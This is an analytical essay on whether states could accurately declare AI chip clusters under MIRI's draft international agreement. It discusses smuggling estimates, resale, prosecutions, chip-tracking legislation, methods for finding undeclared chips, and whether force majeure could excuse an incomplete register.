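A state may have no record of chips that smugglers brought in, owners resold privately, or companies bought before any register existed. By contrast, a state that loses a data centre to a missile still has a list of the chips inside. If somebody has put unrecorded chips into a large cluster, the state's declaration is wrong even though nobody in the government knows it.

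### How a state loses sight of chips

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Feldgoise explained that an AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before anyone uses it, and that each sale creates an opportunity for smuggling. The government of the country where the chip ends up may know only the first importer, if that.

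Resale then spreads the chips further. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, cites a July 2024 newspaper investigation that found more than 70 distributors selling restricted chips in China. One seller told a different newspaper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. An order that size would usually be well above 16 H100-equivalents, the threshold at which MIRI's draft agreement requires a state to declare a cluster.

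The stock of older chips is also large. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia disclosed that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. A register started now would have to reconstruct all the sales and resales of these chips since they were shipped.

### Estimates and prosecutions

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, and is 90 per cent confident that the figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 466,000 physical chips, because newer models count as more than one H100. These chips would provide roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity.

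Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and press reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for false allegations and failed deliveries, then raised it to account for undetected schemes. The range is wide because investigators and journalists might have found anything from 10 to 80 per cent of the trade. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the volume each one sells. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, but their rough agreement is only moderately reassuring because both depend heavily on press reports.

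CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

A chip can also be missing without having been smuggled. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inventory of the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI allows that none of the other 50,000 may have gone to China. A state that had to declare them would still need to find out where they were.

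Prosecutions have started to provide some of the missing information about smuggled chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that one of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges. A plea deal in a smaller case, against a company called Hao Global, indicates that 1,776 H100s probably reached China.

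### Rules on chip location

As of 4 December 2026, American law did not require exported AI chips to report their location, but Congress was close to changing that. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the endorsement as the last approval the bills needed to join the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

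Faisal reports that Nvidia is also acting on its own and will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track chips for American government audits.

These measures would help American export officials more than they would help a state that has to declare its chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a House committee's March 2026 version of the bill, which covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Read literally, it would miss a chip that a company bought in 2023 and has kept in the same building since. A state would also have to ask Washington or the manufacturer for any tracking data on chips in its territory.

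### When the draft requires an excuse

MIRI's draft gives states a strict duty over large chip holdings and a milder one over small ones. Each state "ensures" that all covered clusters in its jurisdiction are in declared facilities, and must find and list them within 120 days. Smaller holdings can stay outside the register, but the state makes "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and to detect anyone who assembles chips into a new covered cluster.

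Suppose customs records show that companies have brought 130,000 H100s into a state and lawfully re-exported 12,000. On day 120 the state's register lists 100,000, which leaves 18,000 unexplained. The register may still be correct, because the state need not list chips that owners hold in separate groups of 16 or fewer. But it would take at least 1,125 such groups to account for the gap, and the draft prohibits splitting up a cluster to avoid declaring it, so the other parties would be right to ask questions.

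Whether the state needs an excuse depends on where the 18,000 chips are:

| Undeclared H100s | Duty under the draft | Does the state need an excuse? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 in an office | None to list them | No |
| 24 that a buyer secretly assembled after the register began | Reasonable efforts to detect the new cluster | Probably only if it made no such efforts |
| 24 already in one laboratory when the agreement took effect | Ensure that the cluster is declared | Yes, on a strict reading |
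| 2,000 already running in a company's warehouse | Ensure that the cluster is declared | Yes, on a strict reading |

The second row involves some interpretation, because the duty to "ensure" covers every large cluster, including new ones. But the draft specifically requires reasonable efforts to find clusters that people assemble from loose chips, and that requirement would make little sense if a state that made its best efforts were still in breach.

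A state could argue that "ensures" has a less strict meaning in the last two rows as well. In a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, an international tribunal read a state's duty to "ensure" that its contractors obeyed the rules as a duty of diligence, not a guarantee. If a tribunal read MIRI's draft the same way, a state that had searched hard would not be in breach and would not need force majeure as an excuse. The main difficulty is that the draft uses "reasonable efforts" in the next paragraph, which suggests that "ensures" requires more.

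### Is smuggling force majeure?

On the strict reading, a state that has missed the warehouse must meet the conditions of Article 23.

Private smuggling can be beyond a state's control, even if the smugglers are its own citizens. But a customs officer who lets a shipment through for a bribe is using an official position, so the state answers for that conduct, as Iraq did for Hussein Kamal's. A ministry that buys smuggled chips for its own laboratory cannot claim ignorance.

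A state would find it much harder to call the smuggling unforeseen. CNAS published its estimate in June 2025, and Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the problem to American senators in December 2026. Any state that joined an agreement later would know its register might miss smuggled chips.

The state could instead argue that smuggling is an irresistible force. Feldgoise says that enforcement could not prevent it completely. But the draft requires a state to find and list large clusters, and officials who missed 2,000 chips at the border can still find the warehouse that holds them.

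Old stock fits force majeure even less well, because no event has occurred. The state did not know where the chips were when it signed, and everyone else knew this. It promised to "ensure" a complete register anyway, so it arguably assumed the risk of failing.

Resale inside the country is the weakest ground for an excuse, because the state can regulate it. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, according to Epoch AI, so the government could order dealers to report their sales. The register goes to a technical body that the United States and China oversee, so dealers and buyers might keep quiet if they feared that the information would reach American prosecutors. An amnesty in the agreement could reduce that fear, but even without one, the state could demand the records.

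Distress does not apply, because a state's not knowing about a warehouse of chips puts no one's life in danger. Necessity does not apply either, because it covers only deliberate breaches, and a state that does not know about the chips has not chosen to breach the treaty.

#### Weak enforcement

Even if smuggling made an accurate register impossible, the plea would fail if the state's own neglect had caused the inaccuracies. Imperfect enforcement alone does not show neglect, because every state's enforcement is imperfect. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the American export-control bureau as so short of resources that it has found smuggling almost impossible to suppress.

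A state has a weaker excuse if it ignored a clear warning. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an example of such a warning from public trade data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap does not prove smuggling or show which country's figures are wrong. But a government that had to declare its chips could compare its own figures with its trading partners', and if it found a gap of billions of dollars and did nothing, a tribunal could reasonably call that neglect. The same applies to a state that appears in a foreign indictment and never questions the companies involved.

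### Impossible to trace, or only expensive?

The semiconductor industry has had a similar argument with Congress. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Like Iran's "materially impracticable", this is a weaker claim than impossibility. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia's staff told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster's account is only moderately strong evidence.

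Researchers at CSET compared five kinds of location check and found that two were good enough, physical inspection and a method that times signals between a chip and trusted servers. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes further methods that governments could introduce in about a year.

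This kind of tracking helps less with old chips because, as Scher and colleagues note, current chips would need a firmware update, which their owners could decline to install. In an appendix to MIRI's draft, they therefore list 11 ways to find existing chips, most of which need no new technology. The table shows which ones they consider very useful for a government searching its own territory, and how soon they expect results. The third column gives the time a cluster would need to reach the draft's limit on AI training.

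| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Expected on the register by | Time to reach the training limit | Very useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellite images, interviews |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, monitoring of the black market |
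| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Mandatory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations, monitoring of the black market |

Given these methods, the state can hardly claim that nobody could have found the 2,000 chips in the warehouse. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so the chips alone would draw 1.4 megawatts. The electricity company and the technicians who installed the cooling would have noticed. The state could also have started with the sellers. Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips through the supply chain instead of searching for hidden data centres, partly because the chip industry has few suppliers. Baker and colleagues add that interviews and whistleblower programmes need relatively little preparation.

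The laboratory with 24 chips is a harder case. It uses about 17 kilowatts, which no satellite would detect, and its owner may have bought the servers second-hand for cash. Scher and colleagues write that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. A state that had ordered owners to report, checked sales records and offered to pay for undeclared chips could plausibly say it had no practical way left to find this laboratory in time. That would be a good argument on impossibility, but the state would still need to identify an irresistible force or unforeseen event.

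A state can at least report how many chips it cannot account for. Epoch AI has built a public tool that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI chips, and a government should be able to make a better estimate from its own files. In the example, the state could file its list of 100,000 chips with a note that it cannot account for another 18,000 imports. The note would not cure a breach, but the other parties would know what to look for.

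### The first register and later ones

The draft's text requires every state to locate all covered clusters within 120 days, but its appendix predicts that those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents will not be found until the second year. Even that timetable assumes that governments have started tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect.

A state whose first register misses the laboratory could use this as evidence that the drafters thought a complete search would take longer. The other parties could reply that the deadline is clear and that a state that could not meet it should not have agreed to it. Correcting the text would be better than relying on force majeure in a situation everyone expects. Scher and colleagues suggest one way to do so, with successive deadlines that start with the largest clusters.

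The argument weakens with each update. A new version of the register is due at least every 90 days, so the eighth is due by day 750, when the two years in the appendix have passed. By then the state has had time to question importers, inspect suspicious buildings and follow up on what it learned from earlier searches. If it still does not know about a laboratory that has been in the same place since before the agreement, it will need to explain what it did in those two years.

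The state should get a reasonable time to discover newly smuggled chips, because it has not had two years to find a shipment that arrives in month 23, although it should also have better border checks by then. Once officials find an undeclared cluster, old or new, the state must add it to the register.

The time limit for chips in rebel-held territory depends on access, as it did for the tanks that Moldova and Georgia could not reach.

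### States with little administrative capacity

A search that is merely expensive for the United States or China may be impossible for a state with a dozen customs investigators, paper records, no satellites and perhaps nobody who can run a sting operation. Such a state can fairly argue that the test in Article 23 is what was possible "in the circumstances", and that its circumstances include the officials it has.

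A state can get outside help with some of this. The draft's appendix allows governments to enlist foreign assistance, and manufacturers hold sales records that a small state could request. A state that never asked would struggle to show that an accurate declaration was impossible. If it asked and got nothing useful, as happened when UNSCOM asked Iraq's foreign suppliers, it would have good evidence that it had not been negligent.

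Force majeure is a poor way to protect a state that lacks the staff to find its chips, because a staff shortage is neither an irresistible force nor an unforeseen event. The state would do better to negotiate a softer duty before signing, such as declaring every cluster it can find after a reasonable search. Companies with something to hide might then move their chips to the countries least able to look for them.

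The negotiators could limit that risk by relaxing the duty only for small clusters. At the rates in the appendix, 2,000 H100s could reach the draft's training limit in about six days, while 24 would need around 16 months. A poor state that overlooked one laboratory with 24 H100s would do little harm. But Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training will let many separate sites work as one. The relaxed duty should therefore not apply to a state that keeps finding small clusters with the same owner and never asks whether they are connected.
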